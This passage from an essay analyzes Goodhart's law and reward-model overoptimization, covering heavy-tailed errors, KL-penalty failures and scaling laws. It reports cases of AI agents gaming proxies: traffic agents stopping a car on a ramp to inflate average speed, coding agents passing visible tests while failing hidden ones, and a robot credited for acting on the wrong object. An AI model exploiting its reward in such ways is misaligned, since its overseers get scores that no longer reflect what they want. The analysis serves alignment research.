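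The third premise is the most contestable. Someone eating a sandwich can't list every possible outcome either. DiGiovanni answers that people understand how sandwiches work and have a long record of eating them safely, but have neither kind of evidence about the distant future. He borrows an example from Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to benefit the far future. Those people might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of supporting science. The example shows that people can miss the most important consideration, but it doesn't show that every comparison is hopeless. The two kinds of bednet, for instance, have such similar unknown effects that only a far-fetched scenario would reverse their ranking.

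Some critics reply that unknown consequences cancel in expectation, as in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni objects that discovering one new consequence should change what people expect of the others, so they are unlikely to cancel exactly. A commenter saw this as good news, because anyone who knows that an estimate is biased can correct it. But correcting it requires knowing the direction of the bias, and DiGiovanni claims that the evidence points in several directions at once. The dispute remains open, and Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique.

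### The Bayesian reply

An orthodox Bayesian denies that any of this prevents a choice. A rational person settles on a credence, calculates the expected value of each option and picks the option with the highest. Two people with the same evidence may settle on different credences, but each can still choose. Greaves allows that this response may be correct.

Bayesians also warn that people with incomplete preferences can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off by their own standards. Suppose the donor has the improved pain relief, worth 7. She may exchange it for bednets, since neither is better by every admissible credence. She may then exchange the bednets for the original pain relief, worth 6. Each exchange is permissible, but she ends up with something worse than she started with by every credence she considers admissible. DiGiovanni answers that she can refuse the second exchange.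 The Bayesian argument works only if she must ignore her earlier choices, and he finds that requirement less plausible than his own premises. His answer succeeds, but it requires her to remember what she has given up.

Another reply is that intuitions about which act is better are at least slightly more reliable than chance, and that this is enough to break a tie. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone knows this to be true for the far future, where intuitions may reflect which possibilities people happen to find interesting. Even if it is true, the options are incomparable rather than tied, so a small extra reason doesn't settle which is better, just as the improved pain relief didn't.

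In practice the two sides are closer than they seem. A donor who settles on 0.55 and funds the bednets does nothing the permissive rule forbids, because an option that is uniquely best by one admissible credence can't be worse than an alternative by all of them. The two sides still disagree about whether 0.55 gives her a reason to choose the nets. This matters for tracking, because her estimate p̂ can't be wrong if the target probability is whatever credence she settles on. It can be wrong if the target is what the evidence supports, but the evidence may support a whole range of probabilities.

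### Tracking without a single target

A proxy can still track its target in a weaker sense. We can calculate the regret of the proxy's choice under every pair of utility and probability functions that people have no good reason to exclude. If the regret is low for every pair, the proxy has succeeded, whichever target one prefers. If it is high for every pair, the proxy has failed, as with the torn-up rubbish in the dolphin pool. If it is low for some and high for others, there is no further fact about whether the choice was good enough.

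Such agreement can be easy to find. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, say a unit of beauty could reasonably be worth anywhere from half a unit of happiness to two units. Pursuing equal amounts of both then loses only about 2.4% of the best possible value at either extreme, while pursuing happiness alone loses 17% at one extreme and 58% at the other. We can therefore tell that pursuing equal amounts is the better policy without deciding how much beauty is worth.

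The first view's bound of 2ε on regret also holds for every admissible utility function, provided the proxy is within ε of them all. But if two admissible functions differ by d on some option, no proxy can be closer than d/2 to both. For the strange meal, with ratings of 2 and 1,000, the smallest achievable ε is 499. The only ways to reduce it are to avoid such meals or find a reason to exclude one of the models.

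The donor doesn't need an exact probability to choose between bednets and pain relief, because excluding a few possibilities can be enough. The nets are better whenever the probability of good effects on population is above 0.46, so research that raised the bottom of her range from 0.4 to 0.47 would settle the question. But this also means that her choice depends on where she sets the bottom of the range. DiGiovanni admits that the ends of such a range are somewhat arbitrary, though he thinks they are less so than a single number. When a comparison depends on whether the range starts at 0.45 or 0.47, it may be indeterminate whether all the credences favor the same option.

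## Whether extreme scores reflect value or error

An option can get a very high proxy score because it is very good or because the proxy overrates it. The six views differ partly over which is more likely. A simple model makes the question precise. Write an option's proxy score as

M = G + ξ

where G, the goal, is the option's target expected utility and ξ is the error. Suppose the decision-maker sets a threshold m and picks at random among the options that score at least m. More optimization pressure means a higher threshold. As m rises, the average goal of the options that pass may keep rising, level off or fall.

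### Light and heavy tails

A 2023 forum analysis, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explains why the answer depends on the tails of the two distributions. Suppose first that G and ξ are independent and standard normal. Large values then become rare so quickly that, of those at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least 5 above it. A high score is therefore most likely to come from moderate amounts of both. For example, a score of 8 is about nine million times as likely to consist of 4 and 4 as of 8 and 0.

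Now suppose both densities fall only as fast as e^(−√x). A score of 8 is then about three times as likely to consist of 8 and 0 as of 4 and 4, and a score of 100 is 63 times as likely to consist of 100 and 0 as of 50 and 50. A very high score is nearly all goal or nearly all error, usually whichever has the heavier tail. An exponential tail is the dividing line, because it makes every split equally likely.

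Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value rises without limit as the score threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal value eventually returns to that of a random pick. They call this second result "catastrophic Goodhart", though the decision-maker loses only the benefit of selecting. When errors are independent, selection can't do worse on average than a random pick, because a better option needs a smaller favorable error to pass any threshold.

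*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several cases in which the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the average goal in three invented examples where the goal is spread this way. The error averages 0.15 in all three. The normal error has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the power-law error exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³.

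| Score demanded | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

At a threshold of 1, the power-law error looks like the least harmful of the three because it is usually small. The average goal peaks at 0.92, when about 8% of options pass, and then falls. With this error, about one option in 2,700 scores 2 or more, compared with fewer than one in a billion when the error is normal.

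El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain the fall by a property of power laws. In this example, if an option worth g scores above a high threshold m, its score exceeds m by (m − g)/2 on average. The worst options that pass therefore tend to have the highest scores, which makes the goal and the score negatively correlated among the top options. As a rough rule, the authors suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between goal and score among all options. A correlation of 0.99 would allow selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require 0.99995. The rule can be too cautious. In the example, ρ is 0.96, so the rule sets the limit at 30%, but the goal keeps improving until only the top 8% are selected.

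El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that a score with heavy-tailed error remains an excellent guide, even under extreme selection, when the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier. They also ran numerical computations with a log-normal error, in which the goal rose, fell and rose again. They had no proof of this and warned that the computations might be unreliable. The result of Kwa and colleagues implies that any second rise is temporary, because the goal in that case is bounded and the log-normal error is unbounded.

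When errors are independent, these results favour correcting estimates before comparing them. Someone who knows both distributions can calculate the average goal value at each score and choose the option with the highest average. With the power-law error, that option scores about 1.1, even if others score 5. Someone who doesn't know the distributions could get some of the same benefit by not demanding very high scores.

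### Small errors about large stakes

Estimates of expected value can have heavy-tailed errors even if the probabilities behind them are nearly right. As with programme C, overestimating the probability of a payoff R by δ adds δR to the estimate, so when payoffs are heavy-tailed, these errors are too. Reducing δ makes the errors smaller but doesn't make their tail lighter.

Suppose a foundation chooses among many programmes whose true expected values are spread evenly between 0 and 9. Each programme pays at least 10 if it succeeds, and the payoff exceeds r with probability (10/r)², independently of the programme's expected value. Because expected values are at most 9, a programme with a huge payoff must have a tiny chance of success. The foundation overestimates that chance by 0.01 for half of the programmes and gets it right for the rest. It then overrates about one programme in 20,000 by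 more than 10 units, which is more than the range of true values. The programmes it rates above 100 have an average true value of 4.6, compared with 4.5 for all programmes.

Halving the probability error to 0.005 makes overestimates of more than 10 units a quarter as common, but programmes rated above 100 are still worth only 4.6 on average. Relative accuracy within 10% would again avoid the problem, because no rating could then exceed 9.9.

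This counts against the view that small errors cost little, at least when it means small absolute errors in probability.

### When the error depends on the goal

Errors are often larger for some kinds of option than for others. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and distinguishes four outcomes as the threshold rises.

| Outcome | Correlation between goal and score among options that pass | Average goal |
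|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The power-law example above is weak by these definitions, because the goal falls back only to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called such cases strong because of the negative correlation.

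The normal case is benign. Let the goal have variance a, the error variance b, and the two a covariance of c, with both averaging zero and a greater than b. For high thresholds, the average goal of the options that pass is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The fraction is the covariance of goal and score divided by the variance of the score, which is the slope of the line that best predicts the goal from the score. If a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, it is 4/5. About four options in a million pass a threshold of 10, and their average goal is about 8. With a threshold of 20, the average is about 16.

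Meanwhile, the correlation between goal and score falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi's approximation for it is

(a + c)√(a + b + 2c) / (m√(ab − c²))

which in this example is about 4.5/m. The correlation is 0.89 among all options, but the formula gives only 0.45 above a threshold of 10 and 0.22 above 20. It falls because the options that pass have nearly the same score, most of them just above the threshold, while their goals still vary as much as before at any given score. The score is then a poor guide to which of these options is best, even though all of them are likely to be very good.

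Dependence can help or hurt. If c is −0.5, the proxy tends to underrate good options, so an option must be better to reach the same score, and the slope rises from 0.8 to 0.875. If c is 0.5, the slope falls to 0.75.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome combines a heavy-tailed error with a dangerous kind of dependence. The goal is never negative, has an exponential distribution and averages 1. The error is more likely to be large when the goal is small:

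P(ξ > x given G = g) = exp(−g((x/η)^k − 1)) for x ≥ η

Averaged over all options, the error follows a power law, exceeding x with probability (η/x)^k. A very large error is strong evidence that g was close to zero, because the exponential would otherwise make such an error almost impossible. Among options that pass a high threshold, the average goal is approximately (η/m)^k, which falls to zero, the lowest possible value.

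The average goal falls faster when k is larger, although a larger k means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, it is about 0.0001 if k is 2 and 0.000001 if k is 3. This doesn't reverse the lesson about heavy tails, because the two cases involve different amounts of searching. About one option in 10,000 passes the threshold if k is 2, and one in a million if k is 3. In both cases the average goal is about equal to the fraction of options that pass, so if the decision-maker instead picks from the best-scoring one in 10,000, the average goal is about 0.0001 for either k.

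Selecting options by their proxy scores can give arbitrarily bad results even when the proxy is unbiased. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail for worse options. As the score required for selection rises, the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit, because selection increasingly favours the worst options, which have the heaviest error tails.

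Light-tailed errors don't guarantee success either. Kwa and colleagues describe a goal with a standard normal distribution and a proxy that is exact whenever the goal is outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, the error is normal with a variance of 4. If every option had this error, the average goal would rise without limit as the proxy score rose. But here options with a goal above 1 have no error, so nearly all the highest scores come from options inside the range with large positive errors, and the average goal can't rise much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the options inside the range that need the smallest errors to score highly are those with a goal close to 1.) Making a proxy more accurate for the best options can therefore lead to worse choices.

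These examples support distrust of strong optimization, although their inventors designed them to make it fail. The dependence between value and error that they require is plausible. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* predicts that complicated plans will have larger effects on the world and be harder to evaluate. It acknowledges that some excellent plans are easier to check, as formal proofs are.

### Why a Kullback–Leibler penalty can fail

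Developers of language models usually limit optimization with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of a threshold. For a new policy P and a reference policy Q, the divergence is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum is over all possible outputs x and the logarithm is natural.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy. For any target average score and any limit on divergence, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Suppose scores under the reference policy exceed x with probability 1/x³. A new policy acts like the reference policy except that, with probability 0.01, it produces an output scoring above 1,000. This raises the average score by about 15, with a divergence of about 0.15. A policy that instead produces outputs scoring above a million, with probability 0.00001, also raises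 the average by about 15, but its divergence is only 0.0003.

The penalty is so small because it depends on the logarithm of how much more common an output becomes, multiplied by how often the new policy produces it. Outputs that score above a million become ten trillion times as common, but the logarithm of that increase is only about 30. If the scores had a standard normal distribution, scores above 1,000 would be so rare that giving them a probability of 0.01 would raise the divergence to about 5,000.

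All the extra proxy score can be error. If the goal is light-tailed, a policy that stays close to the reference policy can't have a much higher average goal value, however high its proxy score. This holds even if error and goal aren't independent. But when they are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference policy raises the average goal value without limit.

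The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that, with a fixed penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might allow more progress toward the goal too. They are more worried about a fixed cap on divergence. A policy at the cap can raise its score by making its few overrated outputs more extreme, and stay within the cap by letting its other outputs get worse. An upper limit on the reward would prevent this, but it can create a new error. If a developer clips the rewards of a stock-trading program, the program has no incentive to limit the size of its biggest losses.

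This result counts against only one way of limiting optimization. Another, the chi-squared penalty, grows much faster as rare outputs become common.

### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues also measured the distribution of scores from two reward models, a small one built on Pythia and a larger one called Starling. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments from which language models build text. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by an ordinary chat model. The small model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores for the written texts. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

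Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for sequences that Starling would rate highly. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35, yet the policy's average score would rise by only about 0.026. The theorem, by contrast, describes large gains in score with little divergence.

The evidence suggests that the errors of these two models are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, because Kwa and colleagues measured scores rather than errors and could search only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Earlier experiments had also found overoptimization in reward models, which independent, light-tailed errors wouldn't cause. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and true value are dependent, since the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score may also make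 an answer worse. If so, the light tails they found offer little reassurance.

In a later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To create heavy tails, they raised a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign, and trained a language model on the results. This leaves the order of any two answers unchanged but makes extreme scores count for much more. They used a stronger reward model, kept out of training, to stand in for the goal. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed while the proxy's scores generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties, which punish large increases in probability more heavily, the stronger model's scores usually rose and then levelled off.

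In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find outputs that a reward model badly overrates. Heavy tails then appeared without any change to the scores. With the KL penalty, an outside evaluator's ratings again rose and then fell, while with the Rényi penalties they levelled off. So a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary text but heavy-tailed on outputs from a model trained to find its mistakes.

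The comparison between penalties is less clear because Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty the same weight. A Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than one of lower order and is usually larger, so the same weight restrains the model more. Part of the benefit may therefore come from less optimization rather than a better kind of penalty. Their theorem also limits only how far the proxy score can rise, without guaranteeing that performance on the actual goal rises with it.

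### Whether the error is random

A proxy's errors are usually systematic, not random noise added to the goal. An expert who can usually tell a good proposal from a bad one may be fooled by one written to manipulate him, and the same trick would fool him every time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar change during training. High scores go with real quality at first, but the model later reaches unfamiliar outputs, where superficial features determine the score. Marklund and colleagues also derive catastrophic outcomes from a proxy that contains too little information, without assuming heavy-tailed error.

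The forum analysis accepts much of this criticism. It calls independence a strong assumption and says that training a model differs from picking at random from the options above a threshold. It also says that splitting a score into goal and error may be unnatural.

The equation M = G + ξ is true by definition, since ξ is the difference between the score M and the goal G. A systematic failure appears in it as an error that has a heavy tail or depends on the goal. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, for example, a program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy predicts the user's satisfaction but underestimates this drift. This mistake isn't random, but across 100,000 settings of the program the errors looked heavy-tailed. Although the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, the setting with the highest proxy score had a goal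 value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

The criticism therefore weakens the reassuring theorems more than the worrying ones, because the proofs that the goal keeps rising under light-tailed errors assume independence, except in the normal case, while the proof that a KL penalty can fail does not assume it.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong outcome is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI systems, because the milder outcomes require narrow conditions that nobody has shown to hold. They add that nobody can locate in advance the point at which the goal starts to fall, and conclude that optimization of these systems needs a limit. The claim about locating that point is easier to defend, because in the table of examples the error that eventually does the most harm looks the best at a threshold of 1. The claim about the default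 is harder to defend, because the strong outcome also requires special conditions, and not knowing how the error depends on the goal isn't evidence that it depends on it in the worst way.

### What to measure

Someone using a particular proxy has to find out how the goal behaves at high scores, and a correlation can mislead them. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy and true rewards during training and treats a drift towards zero as a sign of Goodhart failure. In the normal example above, the correlation also drifts towards zero, but the goal keeps improving. The study also subtracts the gain in true reward, suitably scaled, from the gain in proxy reward. This difference is more informative, but it too rises when the goal is still improving, but more slowly than before.

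A more direct method is to score many options with the proxy, check the true value of a few in each band of high scores, and see whether the average true value still rises from band to band. With the power-law error, about 20 of 11,000 random options would score 1.5 or more. Checking all 20 would give their average true value with a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish 0.75 from the 0.95 that a normal error would give. If the average is still rising in the top band, the decision-maker can keep choosing by the score. If it has levelled off, searching for higher scores wastes effort. If it is falling, they should choose from a lower band or revise the proxy.

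Twenty checks would probably miss a disaster that affects one top option in a thousand. They also require an agreed way to judge true value, which people who doubt there is a single target may not have. Estimating the error's whole tail would tell the decision-maker more. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that this takes many samples, which are often biased, and requires finding out whether the error depends on the goal. Without that knowledge, the checks apply only to the scores they cover. In the power-law example, someone who checked only thresholds up to 1 would see the goal's average value rise to 0.91, with no sign that it was about to fall.

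## Whether accuracy on checked options carries over to chosen ones

People usually check a proxy on ordinary options and then use it to pick an unusual one. A publisher might test a scoring program on last year's manuscripts, then use it to choose one out of ten thousand submissions. The value of the test depends on how much more common manuscripts like the winner are among those the program picks than among those it was tested on.

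Let ρ(x) be the probability of option x under the reference distribution, π(x) its probability under the rule that does the choosing, and e(x) the size of the proxy's error on it. If π(x)/ρ(x) is never more than C, then

Σ π(x)e(x) = Σ [π(x)/ρ(x)] · ρ(x)e(x) ≤ C · Σ ρ(x)e(x)

The average error on chosen options is therefore at most C times the average error on the reference distribution. The quantilizer's guarantee of H/q is the same inequality, with harm in place of error and 1/q in place of C.

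Suppose there are a thousand equally common options, with true values between 0 and 5. The proxy is exact for 999 of them and overrates the other one by 10. The average error is 0.01, and someone who checks 100 options at random has about a 90% chance of finding no error. But the overrated option has the highest score, so a maximizer always picks it. C is then 1,000, and the bound of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 equals the error on the chosen option.

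*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a related bound for language models, using the chi-squared divergence instead of the largest ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ π(x)e(x) ≤ √((1 + χ²) · Σ ρ(x)e(x)²)

If an output's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, C must be at least 1,000, but the change adds only about 0.001 to χ². The χ² version is therefore more useful when a few outputs become much more common but remain rare.

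### From error to regret

Regret is at most the error on the best option plus the error on the chosen one, so the reference distribution has to cover both. Suppose every option has a reference probability of at least ρ_min, and the average error is η. If the chosen option isn't the best one, then

regret ≤ e(a*) + e(â) ≤ η/ρ_min

because the two errors, each weighted by at least ρ_min, can't add up to more than the whole average. A low enough average error therefore does guarantee low regret. With a thousand equally common options, an average error of 0.0001 keeps regret to 0.1.

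However, no fixed level of average error guarantees low regret for every reference distribution. An option worth L less than the best can get the highest score if the proxy overrates it by slightly more than L. If that option is rare enough under the reference distribution, the average error stays below η, but choosing it gives a regret of L. This combination of low error on the reference distribution and high regret from choosing is called an *error–regret mismatch*. It is hard to rule out for language models because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, so some of them must have a probability of 10^−470 or less.

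One remedy is to restrict the selection rule. Taking the best of n draws keeps C to at most n, so if the average error is 0.01 on checked options, it is at most 0.1 on options chosen as the best of ten.

Another is to choose pessimistically. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a greedy rule, which takes the highest estimate, with a pessimistic one that allows for error first. Let b(x) be an allowance large enough that the true value of x is always within b(x) of its estimate, and choose the option with the highest û − b. Then

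u(â) ≥ û(â) − b(â) ≥ û(a*) − b(a*) ≥ u(a*) − 2b(a*)

The regret is at most twice the allowance for the best option. Poor coverage of the other options doesn't raise this limit, because their large allowances count against them. The greedy rule makes no such allowances, so it needs good coverage of every option it might pick.

It is hard to know how large the allowances should be. *Pointwise or Pairwise* points out that a learner must know in advance a limit on how badly its models can fit the truth, and that the safe worst-case limit may be too crude to help. Pessimism also helps little if the best option has poor coverage. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) notes that a reward model trained only on poor attempts may fail to recognize a good one.

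### Errors that optimization misses

The inequality covers the worst case, but an overrated option does harm only if the search finds it. An option with a probability of one in a thousand under the reference distribution has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10 draws and about a 99% chance of appearing in 5,000.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study this for policy gradient training, which makes outputs more likely when they score above the current average. In their simplest case, the model's internal score for output y, which determines its probability, changes at the rate

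π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where r(y) is the reward for y and V is the average reward at that moment. The factor π(y) means that rare outputs hardly move, however much the proxy overrates them.

Shang and colleagues prove that mistaken rewards change the trained policy by at most ε, in total variation distance, if the outputs concerned start with a total probability of at most

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest error, B is an upper bound on the size of the features that describe an output, and T is the training time. With Δ and B equal to 1 and ε at 0.01, this limit falls from about 9 in ten million at T = 1 to about 4 in a hundred billion at T = 2. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but it gives little assurance about long training.

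Some errors in the proxy help training. Suppose a model gives a bad answer (reward 0) 69% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.5) 30% of the time and an excellent one (reward 1) 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.16, and each answer's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and that average. The mediocre answer's score therefore grows at 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102, and the excellent answer's at only 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, its score falls and the excellent answer's grows at 0.0099. Shang and colleagues prove that, without such an error, training can stall near mediocre answers for arbitrarily long.

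The usual test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. This measure treats all mistakes alike. Shang and colleagues devised versions that give more weight to harmful mistakes, and these usually predicted a trained model's performance better, though sometimes still poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that developers often measure accuracy on benchmark answers, but during training the reward model scores only answers from the model in training, which may be quite different from the benchmark answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the whole distributions of proxy and target scores, because comparing averages misses differences among the highest-scoring answers, which affect training more.

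The robotics study *CriticHack* (2026) found a mistake that was not apparent from a reward model's overall accuracy. The model, Robometer, took account of the task in an instruction but not the object it named, so a robot could get credit for doing the right thing to the wrong object. *CriticHack* recommends comparing the reward model's scores for such failures with its scores for the same robot's other attempts. The evidence comes from two simulated tasks and one on real hardware, with at most eight training runs for each objective.

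### The rise and fall of the target

Tracking how the target changes as optimization pressure increases takes many thousands of measurements, which are expensive to get from human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model against each small model and recorded the large model's scores. Coste and colleagues later used the same design to test ensembles.

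Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in the target closely followed

d(α − βd) for the best of n answers, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) in the first case and at d = e^(α/β − 1) in the second. The gain disappears at twice the peak's d for the best of n, and at about 2.7 times the peak's d for reinforcement learning.

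For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25. Since the divergence, d², is about log n − 1, reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall back to zero at about 200 billion answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Results improved with larger reward models and more training comparisons, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The researchers guessed that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this, so an ordinary accuracy check may still help predict how well a reward model withstands optimization.

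Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method isn't necessarily safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by proxy score instead of divergence, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL penalty had the same effect on the target as early stopping.

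They also calculated that retraining the reward model on fresh answers at k evenly spaced points would increase the final gain from reinforcement learning by βd log k, if α and β stayed the same each time. They did not test this, and the formula can't hold for unlimited k.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the stand-in for the truth, but a model's judgements can differ from what people want, and neither formula accounts for that difference. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the systems they tested could not do.

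### Sudden drops

A smooth curve gives some warning of its peak, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases with much less. They built the nine faulty proxies mentioned earlier, for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game about flying a plane, and trained agents with larger and larger neural networks. In five of the nine cases the target reward fell as the agents grew, and in four of those five it dropped suddenly at a certain size.

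One of the four was a traffic simulation like the one described earlier, with average speed as the proxy for a short commute. Agents with small networks merged a car onto the highway by slightly slowing highway traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp.

Other kinds of capability besides network size also mattered. Giving an agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the target reward. In the Atari game, longer training at first raised both rewards, then raised the proxy reward while lowering the target reward.

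The kind of mistake in the proxy also seems to matter. Four proxies included the right considerations but gave one the wrong weight, and only one of these four lowered the target. Four others replaced the considerations with different ones or left one out, and three of those lowered the target. The last proxy measured speed on only part of the road network, and also lowered the target. Nine hand-made cases is a small sample, but the pattern agrees with the example of happiness and beauty, where halving the weight on a consideration did much less harm than leaving the consideration out.

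A correlation check would not have caught most of these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and target over 30 runs of an agent, both early in training and at its highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower in the trained agents but usually still strongly positive, and negative in only one case. An agent can do badly on the target even when its runs with higher proxy rewards also tend to have higher target rewards.

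More capable agents don't always exploit a proxy more. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a specification and some visible tests, then ran their programs on hidden tests. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank as general capability rose, although it never reached zero.

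These results are compatible. A good programmer can pass the visible tests by writing software that works, so skill helps with both sets of tests. In the traffic simulation, blocking the ramp gave the highest average speed, so skill helped the agent find the harmful policy. Before giving a proxy to a more capable agent, people should therefore ask whether the highest attainable score requires giving up something they want.

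### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduced overoptimization, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move at most a KL divergence of K from the starting model. The average gain in true reward is then at most

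σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit has two parts because either divergence or data can be the tighter constraint. For any positive t, a policy within the divergence limit gains at most K/t + tσ²/2, and minimizing this over t gives σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answers, so the developer can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. The highest of N normal values exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, which leads to the second part of the limit.

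Suppose p is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 5.3, so the gain is at most 3.3σ, and allowing a divergence above 5.3 doesn't raise this limit. Taking the best of about 545 answers produces that much divergence. With a million comparisons, a hundred times as many, the limit rises by only about a third, to 4.5σ, and the matching number of answers rises to about 54,000.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order, even if the answers are noisy. They conclude that K should grow roughly as log(pM). Optimizing less would miss possible improvements, while optimizing more would risk overoptimization.

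The theorem doesn't predict a fall in true reward, however. Its proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so a higher average proxy score always means a higher average true reward. The second view recommends this correction, and with it the gain levels off instead of declining. The theorem therefore gives the point where more optimization stops helping, whereas optimizing a reward model with systematic errors may start to do harm earlier.

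In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the true target, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and each was then used to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gain in the target grew almost exactly linearly with √log M. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit to √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

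A formula in log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment can't distinguish it from √log M, although √log M fit better for the larger proxies. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the number of answers needed to reach it. The researchers found each peak by looking at the target scores, which a developer usually can't do. A developer also doesn't know p, so the rule for K shows how the limit should grow with the data, but not where it should start.

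### One proxy under three methods

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses an example with five possible outputs to show why a proxy's safety depends on how people optimize it. The outputs, their usual frequencies and their scores are:

| Output | Frequency | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
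| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

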